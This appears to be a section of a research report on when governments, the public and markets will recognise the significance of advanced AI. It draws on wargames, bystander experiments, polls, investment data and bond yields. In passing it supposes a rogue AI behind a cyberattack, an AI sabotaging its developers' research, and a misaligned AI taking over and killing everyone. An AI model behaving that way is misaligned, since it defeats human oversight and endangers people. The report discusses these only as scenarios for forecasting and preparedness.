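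The players acting as the government reacted in the first round, but their preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they saw the incident as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves near Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation in the same week. So a government can be fully alert to an emergency and still act in the first days in ways that make the right response harder.

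Many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible by the second round. They wanted to shut down particular robots and machines rather than all of them, but doubted that the government could. They had no list of the infrastructure most in need of protection, and most of the people able to analyse the AI worked for private companies. The players found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of military communications. A government could take these measures before it knows whether the danger is real.

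A second scenario begins with a claim about AI instead of an attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of it. In the scenario, intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support. The players first had to judge whether either claim was credible, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly.

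The same briefing alerted some players to AI's value and others to its danger. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who expected whoever came first to gain a lasting advantage were ready to bypass normal government procedures. Players who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. The players also disagreed about how much time was left, partly because they had different ideas of what AGI was.

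*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten more exercises, with 119 participants. The proposed capabilities again include some that take time to build, such as early warning of biological threats and ways to track the spread of dangerous AI.

These exercises provide almost no evidence about when a real government would wake up. The players react in the first round because the organisers have called them to an emergency meeting and handed them the evidence, with no election or budget to distract them. The organisers also invited many people who already worked on AI or were interested in it. Smith and colleagues chose a rogue AI because the harm could be very large, though they acknowledged that it was unclear how such a risk might appear. They also expected American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, so their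 exercises begin with one. Even if players reacted quickly in all 52 sessions, that would not be a reason to expect an early wake-up. A better test would be to hide the first signs of danger among routine business and count how many rounds pass before a player raises them.

A scenario's probability may matter less for planning. Sarma and colleagues point out that governments prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and they recommend treating AGI scenarios the same way. They also want forecasts to show how outcomes depend on people's decisions, because a probability alone gives officials little to act on. Repeated exercises are well suited to showing this. Organisers could rerun the cyberattack scenario with a tested shutdown plan in place and see whether the players still thought they had started too late.

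## Experiments and surveys on how people respond to warnings

Unlike players in a crisis exercise, who are told that something is wrong, people outside an exercise first have to decide whether an odd event is an emergency, and they often watch how others react as they decide. In his 2017 essay on fire alarms, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this habit would keep most people from acting on AGI until it was too late. He based part of his argument on a 1968 experiment in which students sat in a room filling with smoke.

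### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm

Yudkowsky thinks fire alarms work mostly by making it socially acceptable to leave, rather than by informing people of a fire. He could not remember an alarm that had turned out to be a real fire, so he considers a ringing bell weaker evidence than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people who would hesitate over the smoke walk out when they hear the bell. The bell creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone has heard it and knows that the others have heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

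Yudkowsky claims that nothing short of a working AGI will create common knowledge that it is time to act. One reason is that sceptics can explain away any achievement. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess needs less general intelligence than many had supposed. The impressive tasks that machines master first tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Yudkowsky thought the methods behind AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, were more general than Deep Blue's. But a sceptic could still reply that Go had turned out to be easy, and nobody can check how often a victory at Go comes ten years before AGI, because there is only one Earth to observe.

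Experts may not see a breakthrough coming either. According to Yudkowsky, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, and everyone else has less information for predicting it.

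Yudkowsky also doubted that most confident forecasts of a distant AGI were based on any model of progress. At a conference where prominent researchers were agreeing that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a language test that requires common sense. The best systems then scored 50% to 60%. Within months a system had reached about 70%, which was much closer to the predicted limit but still below it.

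Yudkowsky gathered from articles by leading researchers what would convince them that AGI was near. They would have to see how to build it with their existing tools, find that their own work no longer felt difficult, or be impressed by how intelligent an AI seemed in conversation. He expected all three signs to come too late, and he treated the third as equivalent to AGI itself. He was wrong about that equivalence. A reader later asked under his essay whether ChatGPT, which seemed pretty smart in conversation, was therefore already an AGI. Many people had by then been impressed by an AI's conversation and, as his broader claim would predict, this had not settled the argument.

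Yudkowsky's forecast about embarrassment has held up less well. He thought it might become acceptable to say that AGI was ten or fifteen years away only very shortly before it arrived. The embarrassment has since faded, at least among professional AI forecasters, who by 2025 were openly publishing dates around 2030. Critics such as Naam still dispute the trends behind such forecasts. If AGI does arrive around 2030, Yudkowsky will have been roughly right about the timing too.

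He concluded that people should not wait for an alarm. Someone who feels too uncertain to support a policy can imagine a world where everybody gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and agrees that the policy is the right response. If supporting it would feel easy in that world, the hesitation was about other people's opinions and had little to do with AI. He had also noticed that early MIRI supporters who planned to donate "next year" often put it off again when that year came.

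The argument is about recognizing AI's dangers, and it applies less well to recognizing its economic value. An investor who privately believes AI will be valuable can buy shares while other people's lack of interest keeps the price low, but a person who calls for a slowdown achieves almost nothing until others join. So if fear of looking foolish holds people back, it should delay governments and the public more than investors.

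### The smoke-filled room

Latané and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) describes an experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while white smoke entered the room through a vent. Some students were alone. Others sat with two actors told to show no concern. The rest sat in groups of three students, none of whom knew about the test.

Seventy-five percent of the students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with the two calm actors. In five of the eight groups of three ordinary students, no one reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

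If each of the three students in an ordinary group had been as likely to report the smoke as a student sitting alone (75%), at least one would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone did in only three of the eight groups, or 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if the true rate for lone students were only 50%, the same calculation would give five or more silent groups out of eight about once in 800 experiments.

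Psychologists explain the silence by pluralistic ignorance, in which people who are worried mistakenly believe that the others are not. Each of the three people is unsure about the smoke but tries to look calm while checking how the others react. Each then sees the others looking calm and takes this as evidence that there is nothing to worry about.

Yudkowsky emphasises the fear of looking foolish, but Latané and Darley leaned towards the view that calm companions change what a person believes the smoke to be. Students who had stayed in the room said afterwards that they had rejected the idea of a fire and thought the smoke was steam, vapour from the air conditioning or artificial smog. Two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

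The difference affects what a warning would have to do. People who privately believe in the danger but are ashamed to show it need a public sign that concern is respectable, while those persuaded by the general calm that there is no danger need better evidence, or someone they trust to explain what they are seeing. An earlier experiment by the same two psychologists suggests that shame isn't the only reason people fail to respond, because participants responded less to an emergency when others could also perceive it, even if those others couldn't see how they responded. They may have felt less responsible, knowing that somebody else could deal with it.

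### Later experiments and street cameras

Psychologists have since run many experiments on the bystander effect, the finding that people are less likely to help when others are present. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations on average. This is much smaller than the effect of the two calm actors, who lowered the reporting rate from 75% to 10%. By a standard conversion, an effect of average size would lower it from 75% to about 61%.

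The effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous, when the other bystanders were ordinary participants instead of actors told to do nothing, and when they were not strangers. Fischer and colleagues think that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, which makes them readier to act whoever is watching. In an earlier experiment led by Fischer, which The Psychologist reported, participants saw either a small, thin man or a large one become violent towards a woman. The table compares the participants' responses with those of Latané and Darley's students.

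| Situation | Acted when alone | Acted with others present |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke, with two calm actors | 75% | 10% |
| Small attacker, with one companion | 50% | 6% |
| Large attacker, with one companion | 44% | 40% |

The bystander effect almost disappeared with the large attacker. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites the 2011 analysis as showing that the effect doesn't hold at all in violent or dangerous emergencies, but the analysis's abstract describes a weaker effect in dangerous situations generally and no negative effect in certain ones. The effect is easy to find in trivial situations. For *Be Responsible?*, a researcher dropped eight pens in front of 259 pedestrians, who helped more often when no unresponsive bystanders were around.

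How these results apply to AI depends on which row of the table the evidence resembles. Many possible signs of danger are more like the smoke. A test result that might show an AI sabotaging its developers' research, as in *AI 2027*, also has innocent explanations, and other people's calm matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. An AI that had plainly attacked somebody would be more like the large man. Some people are in a similar position to the two actors, because they sell AI or have publicly dismissed its risks and so have reason to look relaxed. Most people have no such reason, so the 10% figure is probably too pessimistic as a guide.

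Another problem with reasoning from a room to a society is that the bystander effect describes one person's chance of acting, not the chance that anyone acts. Suppose three people are together and the others' presence lowers each one's chance of reporting smoke from 75% to 61%. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is still 94%, higher than for a person alone. The groups in the smoke-filled room reported smoke less often than that because their members did not decide independently.

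In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security camera recordings of 219 public disputes, from heated arguments to serious violence, in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. On average, 16 bystanders were present. At least one stepped in 91% of the time, for example by calming someone down or pulling an aggressor away, and each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about 10%. There was no significant difference between the three cities, although people in Cape Town feel much less safe in public.

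These recordings are better evidence about emergencies than an experiment with actors, but the bystanders included everyone except the two people in the dispute, so some may have been friends of one side. On average, just under four bystanders intervened, less than a quarter of those present.

Philpot and colleagues' recordings of street fights give good reason to expect that someone will speak up in a crisis, but they can't show how many people will follow. Four people can usually stop a street fight, while slowing down the development of a dangerous technology takes far more, including legislators, company boards and probably foreign governments. Yudkowsky and others had already been raising the alarm about AI for years, and that was not enough.

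### Grace's objections

The most thorough criticism of the fire alarm argument is *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) by Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI. Grace accepts that embarrassment makes people respond too little to some risks, but she disputes that fire alarms fix this, or that people generally need anything like a fire alarm.

People often stay in a building after a fire alarm goes off. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm rang as well, and the participant surrounded by actors stayed in the room anyway. In another film, people who heard an alarm sat and waited for somebody to tell them what to do, some growing more nervous, and then promptly obeyed a person in a vest. In a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, ten people died in the restaurant while everyone else in the eight-floor building escaped. Some accounts blame the diners' reluctance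 to leave before finishing or paying for their meals, though Grace is not sure how well supported this is.

She suspects that when alarms do work, it is largely because of authority. Students leave a dormitory, whether it is on fire or someone has burnt toast, because the university requires them to, and obeying a rule doesn't make them look frightened. Whoever wrote the rule was not in danger at the time, so they had no fear to hide either. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay made the related point that people respond to fire alarms because schools have drilled them since childhood.

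The most useful part of her criticism for anyone planning ahead is her claim that a fire alarm is something people build, and that AI lacks one mainly because nobody has built it. The triggers that Sarma and colleagues recommend, which planners choose in advance, would be alarms in this sense. An official needs less courage to act because AI has passed an agreed threshold than to act on a personal judgement. But somebody still has to persuade a government to adopt the threshold while most people are calm.

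Grace thinks that groups normally become concerned through conversation. Someone casually asks whether anyone can smell smoke, another person agrees, and a third gets up to look. The group eventually acts if each step meets with more concern, but the worry fades if people respond with jokes. She was once with a group of colleagues in a foreign city when they heard a very loud bang. Her colleagues remarked on it, joked about it and changed the subject, while she quietly kept looking for news on her phone. By her account, concern about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering spread from a few worried people, without a single moment that freed everyone to show concern at once.

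She adds that large groups tend to split into sides. Once a few people have left the building, joining them is much easier than going first. People then earn approval from their own side, and may even compete to sound worried. A debate about AI with organised campaigns on both sides is past the stage that the smoke experiment studied, because its participants have companions and risk little by disagreeing with the other side.

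Grace also questions whether the experiment revealed a mistake. A group notices and knows more than one person, so its calm might be justified, and perhaps people on their own are too easily alarmed. Nobody in the smoke-filled room was in danger. The argument seems less convincing for the groups that sat coughing, but it is a fair reason not to assume that the more frightened party is always right.

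Fear is also not the only thing people hide. Grace finds it similarly hard to do other things that the people around her are not doing, such as wearing a cape in public, correcting a professor's equation, or leaving a room full of people if banknotes seem to be falling past the window. A reader who summarized *Beyond fire alarms* in the comments observes that most of the broader explanations for this reluctance still imply that people take fewer precautions when others are watching.

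The two writers agree more than the titles of their essays suggest. Both want people to correct for social pressure and to act on evidence before it is overwhelming. They mainly disagree about whether ordinary discussion can bring society to act in time, which depends partly on takeoff speed. Discussion may well be enough if takeoff lasts a decade, but a takeoff of less than a year would leave little time for concern to spread from a few worried people to a majority and then into law. Grace herself concedes that the process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge".

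### Showing people warnings about AI

A survey experiment can measure how a warning affects opinions. Researchers randomly assign participants to read different texts, then compare their answers. With enough participants, chance is unlikely to produce a large difference between the groups, so the texts are the likely cause of any that appears.

Hoes and Gilardi used this method to examine the common complaint that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people who encountered stories about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. A warning can therefore change people's minds to some degree without displacing their other worries.

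The complaint may still be right about institutions, which an experiment on individual readers does not test. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook well-documented social and economic harms. A person can hold two worries at once, but a regulator with a fixed budget has to divide its staff between them.

The wording of a warning may matter too. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) measured how far participants' views moved by asking them about AI before and after they read a briefing on its risks. The researchers randomly varied the kind of AI system described and whether the language made it sound like a person. Because all the briefings were about risks, comparing them isolates the effect of the language, not the effect of receiving a warning.

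Neither kind of experiment shows how long a change in opinion lasts unless the researchers contact the same people again weeks later. The effect of a frightening text may fade once the reader goes back to work. Participants also read what the researchers give them, whereas outside the study they might never open the article, or might read a rebuttal the same day.

Surveys also differ from the smoke-filled room in that people usually answer them alone. This puts them in the position of the lone students, three-quarters of whom reported the smoke. A warning that raises concern in a survey has persuaded people in private, but the 1968 results suggest that many of them would not raise the subject in a meeting where nobody else seems worried.

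### What the polls record

Polls give a wider view of opinion, but they can't show what caused it. Surveys of the American public have consistently found more concern than excitement about AI, according to a review of the evidence in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). Most people also favour regulation. One study in that review found that American voters and AI experts both wanted regulation, but voters thought that risks to society as a whole were more likely and would be more severe.

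Judged by attitudes alone, much of the American public had already woken up to the danger of AI by the mid-2020s, and was more worried than the experts.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) compares American surveys from 2021 and 2023. The 2023 survey had 1,169 respondents and ran in April and May, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Its respondents saw AI as significantly more threatening than those in 2021 had. They also expected sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings or experiences of its own, to arrive sooner, with a median estimate of five years. The timing fits the idea that ChatGPT changed people's minds, but the surveys had different respondents and no comparison group of people who had never heard of ChatGPT.

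The wording of a survey question limits what the answers can mean. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey about options for regulation, began with the question "do you think that AI presents an opportunity or a risk to human society?" Respondents chose a number from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk). Someone who expects AI to cure diseases but fears that it could escape human control might choose 4, and so might someone who thinks AI will never matter much. The first person takes AI progress seriously and the second doesn't, yet their answers would be identical. Asking whether people are more concerned than excited has the same weakness, because it combines AI's value and its danger in one answer.

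Another question in the survey was "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" Respondents could agree without accepting any tradeoff, because the question doesn't mention higher prices, slower products or a lost lead over China. Respondents were also asked whether their country should work with others on global problems even if this reduces its sovereignty. Agreeing with that does mean accepting a tradeoff, but the question is about global problems in general, not AI.

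People can also worry about AI without making it a priority. A voter can give the most worried answer to every question about AI and still choose a candidate because of rents or hospital waiting times. The survey that the AI Futures Project used to track how prominent AI is in the public's mind had shown no increase by August 2026. Politicians respond to what voters care about most, so policy can easily stay the same if voters are very worried about AI but rank other issues above it.

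Concern also does not imply a belief that very advanced AI is close. In *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), members of the Swedish public judged transformative developments in AI to be unlikely, in contrast to the forecasts of both enthusiasts and people who expect catastrophe. According to the study, this attitude might lead governments to spend too little on long-term safety. Older respondents tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence sooner, while people who said they knew more about AI tended to expect it slightly later.

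The Swedish answers seem hard to reconcile with the American estimate of five years. Different countries and years may explain some of the gap, but the questions also differed. Someone who does not expect AI to transform the economy may still think sentience is near after hearing a chatbot talk about its feelings. Many people answering such questions have probably never thought about them before.

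Even experts' answers about dates can depend heavily on the wording of the question. Yudkowsky's essay cites a 2017 survey by Grace and colleagues of 352 machine learning researchers. Asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, they gave a 50% chance of this happening within 44 years. A randomly chosen part of the sample was instead asked a very similar question, when all occupations could be automated, and answered 121 years. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the researchers had no real model behind their forecasts. A reader suggested, more charitably, that the second group had first given dates for several particular occupations and may have pushed the final date back to stay consistent with them. Either way, a change of a few years between two public polls about AGI is weak evidence of a wake-up unless the wording and order of the questions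 stayed the same.

A poll could test Yudkowsky's explanation more directly by asking people how worried they are about AI and how worried they think others are. If there is pluralistic ignorance, they should underestimate how worried others are. Published polls should already have corrected some of that mistake, since they keep finding that most people are more concerned than excited about AI. If embarrassment were the main thing holding the public back, those findings should have made a visible difference. AI apparently still ranks low among people's concerns, which suggests the obstacle is simply that they have other things to worry about first.

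## Investment figures and market prices

In Davidson's model, the number of chips in the world grows by 22% a year after wake-up. By 2026, technology companies were increasing their spending on AI data centres much faster than that. But long-term interest rates, which should rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy, had risen only modestly.

### Capital spending since 2022

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which together pay for most AI infrastructure. The 2026 figure comes mainly from the companies' own forecasts. None had issued a forecast for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year from contracts and other disclosures. The growth rates below are instantaneous, like Davidson's.

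| Year | Spending ($ billion) | Growth on the previous year | Compared with American output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | – | 0.6% |
| 2023 | 150 | −3% | – |
| 2024 | 226 | 41% | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 381 | 52% | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 68% | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 37% | 3.4% |

Over the four years to 2026, the average growth rate is ln(755/155)/4, or about 40% a year. The shares in the last column are slightly too high, because the companies spend some of this money outside the United States. Even so, the 2026 forecast is well above the late-1990s telecommunications boom, which peaked at about 1.5% of output, and about six times the peak share of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme.

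Companies have also committed to future spending. Microsoft's signed leases that had not yet begun grew from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026. OpenAI has committed to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity on Amazon's own AI chips and Anthropic to 5 gigawatts, both starting to ramp up in 2027. At the $12.5 billion per gigawatt that Wachter and Wachter assume, these 7 gigawatts would cost about $88 billion. These commitments can't be added to the table because Wachter and Wachter already used them to estimate 2027 spending. They also show that part of the demand behind the boom comes from AI developers, whose ability to pay depends on how much AI earns.

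### Has investment reached Davidson's faster rate?

The 40% and the 22% measure different things. Davidson's figure is for the number of chips, while capital spending also pays for buildings, power equipment and Amazon's warehouses, and rises when prices rise. Five companies can also buy a larger share of the world's chips without world production increasing.

Annual spending also grows faster than the stock of equipment it pays for. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, and that in 2022 the companies were only replacing what wore out. They would then have owned equipment worth $620 billion (155 ÷ 0.25). Adding each later year's spending and subtracting the lost value gives about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2026. The stock grew by an average of 21% a year, but by 47% in 2026.

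The revenue of the whole chip industry is a closer match to Davidson's parameter, and he used it for his growth rate before wake-up. The consultancy Deloitte cites forecasts that this revenue would rise by 22% to $772 billion in 2025 and then to $975 billion in 2026.

| Measure | Instantaneous growth a year |
|---|---|
| Davidson's number of chips, before wake-up | 6–18% |
| Davidson's number of chips, after wake-up | 22% |
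| Chip industry revenue, 2024–2026 (forecast) | 22% |
| The five companies' stock of equipment, 2022–2026 | 21% |
| The five companies' capital spending, 2022–2026 | 40% |
| Spending on computing and storage hardware for AI, year to mid-2025 | 98% |

The figure in the last row is so high probably because chipmakers and their customers moved from other products to AI, much as factories switched to munitions in wartime. Such a shift can supply AI developers quickly, but it can't continue for long without new factories.

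On the best available measure, investment is growing at the rate Davidson expected after wake-up, which is moderately good evidence that the leaders of large technology companies have woken up to AI's value. The evidence would be stronger if it covered more than two years of forecast revenue, or if 22% were further from the top of his earlier range. Capital spending has grown fivefold since 2023, when Astral Codex Ten wondered whether wake-up had already happened but doubted it because investors were not yet on anything like a wartime footing.

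Investment is still far below the optimal level in GATE. The five companies' forecast investment for 2026 is about 0.7% of world output, and even GATE's more conservative optimum of 15% is about 20 times higher.

### What the spending implies about beliefs

Wachter and Wachter infer beliefs from spending by assuming that the companies are not knowingly wasting money. A company should keep buying equipment until the last purchase earns just enough to cover its wear and the return investors require. In their model, if AI becomes *b* times as productive, the best amount of equipment to own is also *b* times as large.

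The companies start with $620 billion of equipment. In the first year they replace the quarter that wears out and expand the stock to *b* times its old size, which costs 620 × (*b* − 0.75). In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. Setting the total equal to the $2,452 billion in the table for 2024 to 2027 gives

620 × (1.75*b* − 0.75) = 2,452, so *b* ≈ 2.7.

Managers are therefore spending as if AI had become, or was about to become, 2.7 times as productive as before the boom. This result doesn't depend on what return investors require, as long as that return stays the same. The estimate for 2027 makes up 44% of the total, so if spending that year only matched the forecast for 2026, *b* would fall to about 2.4.

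This large productivity gain applies to a sector that produced only about 3% of output, so by 2030 it would make the American economy about 5% larger than it would otherwise have been. That is roughly ten times what studies of individual work tasks suggest, but far less than what AGI might do.

Wachter and Wachter also describe much larger gains by 2030, of 20% if one more boom of the same size follows and 58% if two do. They assume a 50% chance of another boom in 2029 and again in 2030, so the 58% case has a one-in-four chance. They chose 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty and did not infer it from company spending, which up to 2027 supports a belief in only the first boom.

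Managers could also be wrong, as telecommunications companies were in the late 1990s when they laid far more optical fibre than customers turned out to need. A race can lead to excessive spending even if companies are right about the technology, because each may invest as if it will win most of the market. To measure this effect, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it would be the only one to survive. The implied gain ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so even a company that expected to have the market to itself would need AI to become much more productive. They write in their slides that if no boom comes, the result will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

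Some of the estimate's simplifications make it too low. The total leaves out xAI and several smaller data-centre companies, and assuming, more realistically, that most purchases come near the end of the period would raise *b* to between 3.4 and 5.0. But companies may already be building for later booms, in which case the first one need not be so large.

### The argument from interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a different test of investors' beliefs in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer more to attract lenders, so real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) should rise. A standard formula for the effect of growth is

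*r* = ρ + σ*g*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of the economy, ρ is how much people prefer money now to money later, and σ is how strongly they want to keep their consumption steady. The risk of death is part of ρ. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Share prices are a worse guide. The danger of extinction should lower them, and even safe AI has an uncertain effect, because higher interest rates reduce what future profits are worth today.

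Chow and colleagues then allowed for uncertainty about when transformative AI would arrive. They assumed a 15% chance that it would kill everyone and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30% a year. The table shows how much each forecast should raise the real interest rate on a 30-year loan, compared with expecting no such AI.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
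|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The actual American rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. By 31 March 2026 it had reached 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years, Halperin said in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). If AI caused the whole increase, investors would have gone from ignoring transformative AI to giving it a roughly 20% chance of arriving by 2043. Halperin thought central banks' fight against inflation was a more likely cause, though heavy borrowing by technology companies was probably contributing. He still concluded that markets did not expect explosive growth within ten years.

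Historical evidence gives the theory some support. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates have tended to precede faster growth. But the data cover only a few decades, with growth rates far below 30%. For the risk of death, Chow and colleagues had to rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

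Even if the theory is right, interest rates can't show whether investors have woken up to AI's value or to its danger. The predicted rate rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% when the assumed chance of extinction, given that transformative AI arrives, goes from 0% to 100%. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned AI could take over and kill everyone before the market had a chance to wake up, in which case rates might give no warning.

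### Bond yields around model releases

A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets at its current price, so government bond yields show how long-term interest rates respond to news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how US yields moved around the release of new AI models. Its July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if good news about AI made investors expect explosive growth.

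Andrews and Farboodi separated good news from bad using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first 17. When Andrews and Farboodi picked dates at random from the same years, they found a change in yields this large less than 1% of the time for a window of 15 trading days on either side, and 4% of the time for 30 days. A second test, which allows for companies timing their releases in response to one another, gave 3% and 12%.

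The result is fairly robust for such a small sample. It keeps the same direction when any three releases are removed, though it is then not always statistically significant. However, neither the American stock market as a whole nor the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several of the laboratories use, showed a clear response, which is a reason to doubt the result. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) complicates it further, because it found that yields fell only around the release of closed models and rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

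There is no agreed explanation for the fall. The economics blog Marginal Revolution discussed an earlier version of the paper in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) and answered the question in the paper's title with "No". On that reading, each release made investors less hopeful about growth or less worried about an extreme outcome. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, an average release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the total would be about 1.5 points, most of a rich country's normal growth. Investors seem unlikely to have become so pessimistic during an investment boom, and the revised paper, unlike the blog, argues that they do take transformative AI seriously.

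Other explanations let yields fall on news that investors regard as good:

- Faster growth would bring in more tax and make government debt safer. Hanno Lustig, writing with Kung and Paron in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt. However, the price of insurance against an American default barely moved around the releases.
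- The gains may go to rich people, who save much of what they receive and put some of it into bonds.
- Workers who expect AI to replace them may save more. Caleb Maresca built a model with unequal gains of this kind, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), where growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate still falls to near zero.

Maresca's model is the most serious challenge to the argument from interest rates, because in it low rates need not mean low expectations. Chow and colleagues had anticipated the point about inequality, arguing that rich investors have more influence on prices and that growth of 30% a year could hardly leave most people out. Their argument is weaker at Maresca's growth rate of 11%, where many workers might lose their incomes before they saw any benefit.

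The yield studies at least make it unlikely that bond investors are ignoring AI. PIMCO, a large bond manager, has argued that AI may lower real rates for some years by increasing demand for safe assets, even if it later raises growth. An investor who holds this view may have thought hard about AI without betting on higher rates.

### Why companies spend heavily while interest rates stay low

The spending and the bond prices partly reflect different people's decisions. A few executives direct the spending on data centres, while pension funds, banks and governments around the world hold bonds. The executives see unreleased models and may know more, but they also have more reason to be optimistic about their own products. This can't be the whole explanation, because anyone who shares the executives' optimism can bet on higher interest rates.

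Fear of falling behind could explain some of the spending. An executive who doubts that AI will pay off may still invest, because lacking computing power would be worse than having too much. Such companies would act as if they had woken up, and Davidson's model would treat them that way, since it depends only on their spending. But the boom would be fragile, because a company that invests only to keep up with its rivals can stop when they do.

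The simplest explanation is that investors expect large gains that fall well short of AGI. If AI makes the economy 5% larger by 2030 and adds nothing after that, it raises average growth over 30 years by less than 0.2 percentage points a year. With σ at 1, the 30-year real interest rate should rise by the same amount, which is too small to distinguish from its ordinary movements. Even a 58% gain would raise the rate by only about 1.5 percentage points. Wachter and Wachter get a similar result from a model that includes risk. In that model, growth eventually averages about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point because people keep saving when they are unsure whether booms or disasters will come.

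Heavy spending on AI is therefore compatible with modest interest rates. In 2026, Halperin expected something like the late 1990s, with a surge in growth and very profitable AI companies, but not growth of 30% a year in the next five years. Someone could invest hundreds of billions of dollars on that basis. They would have woken up in Davidson's sense, which requires faster investment but not a belief that AGI is near.

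Markets could still be wrong. In 2023, Chow and colleagues estimated that if real interest rates should be three percentage points higher, investors could make at least $1 trillion by betting against US government bonds. That is a strong reason to expect somebody to correct the error. But a bet on a distant event can lose money for years first, and a fund whose clients withdraw their savings in the meantime won't profit even if it is right. The executives could equally be mistaken, and AI companies' revenues will probably show that sooner than 30-year bonds will.

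## Events from 2022 to 2026 proposed as the wake-up

Spending figures suggest that technology companies have woken up to AI's value, but don't show why. Between April 2022 and November 2026, people proposed at least five events as the moment when society began, or should have begun, to take AI seriously. Such an event would be useful to forecasters if someone had named it in advance, people with power soon made a decision that required a sacrifice, and the change lasted.

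The table applies these tests. The six-month limit for decisions is arbitrary, but a shorter limit would exclude most budgets and executive orders, and a longer one would include more decisions that had other causes.

| Event | Named beforehand? | Who reacted | Decisions within six months | Did they last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for a fire alarm on LessWrong, April 2022 | No | Forum readers | None known | The author withdrew the call within days |
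| ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letters, 2022–23 | Only loosely | The public, companies, then governments | Investment in AI companies; voluntary safety commitments; an American executive order | The investment did; the order lasted 15 months |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | As a type: a "Sputnik moment" | Investors and governments | Bans on official devices; limits on chip sales to China | Share prices recovered; the US reversed the chip limits |
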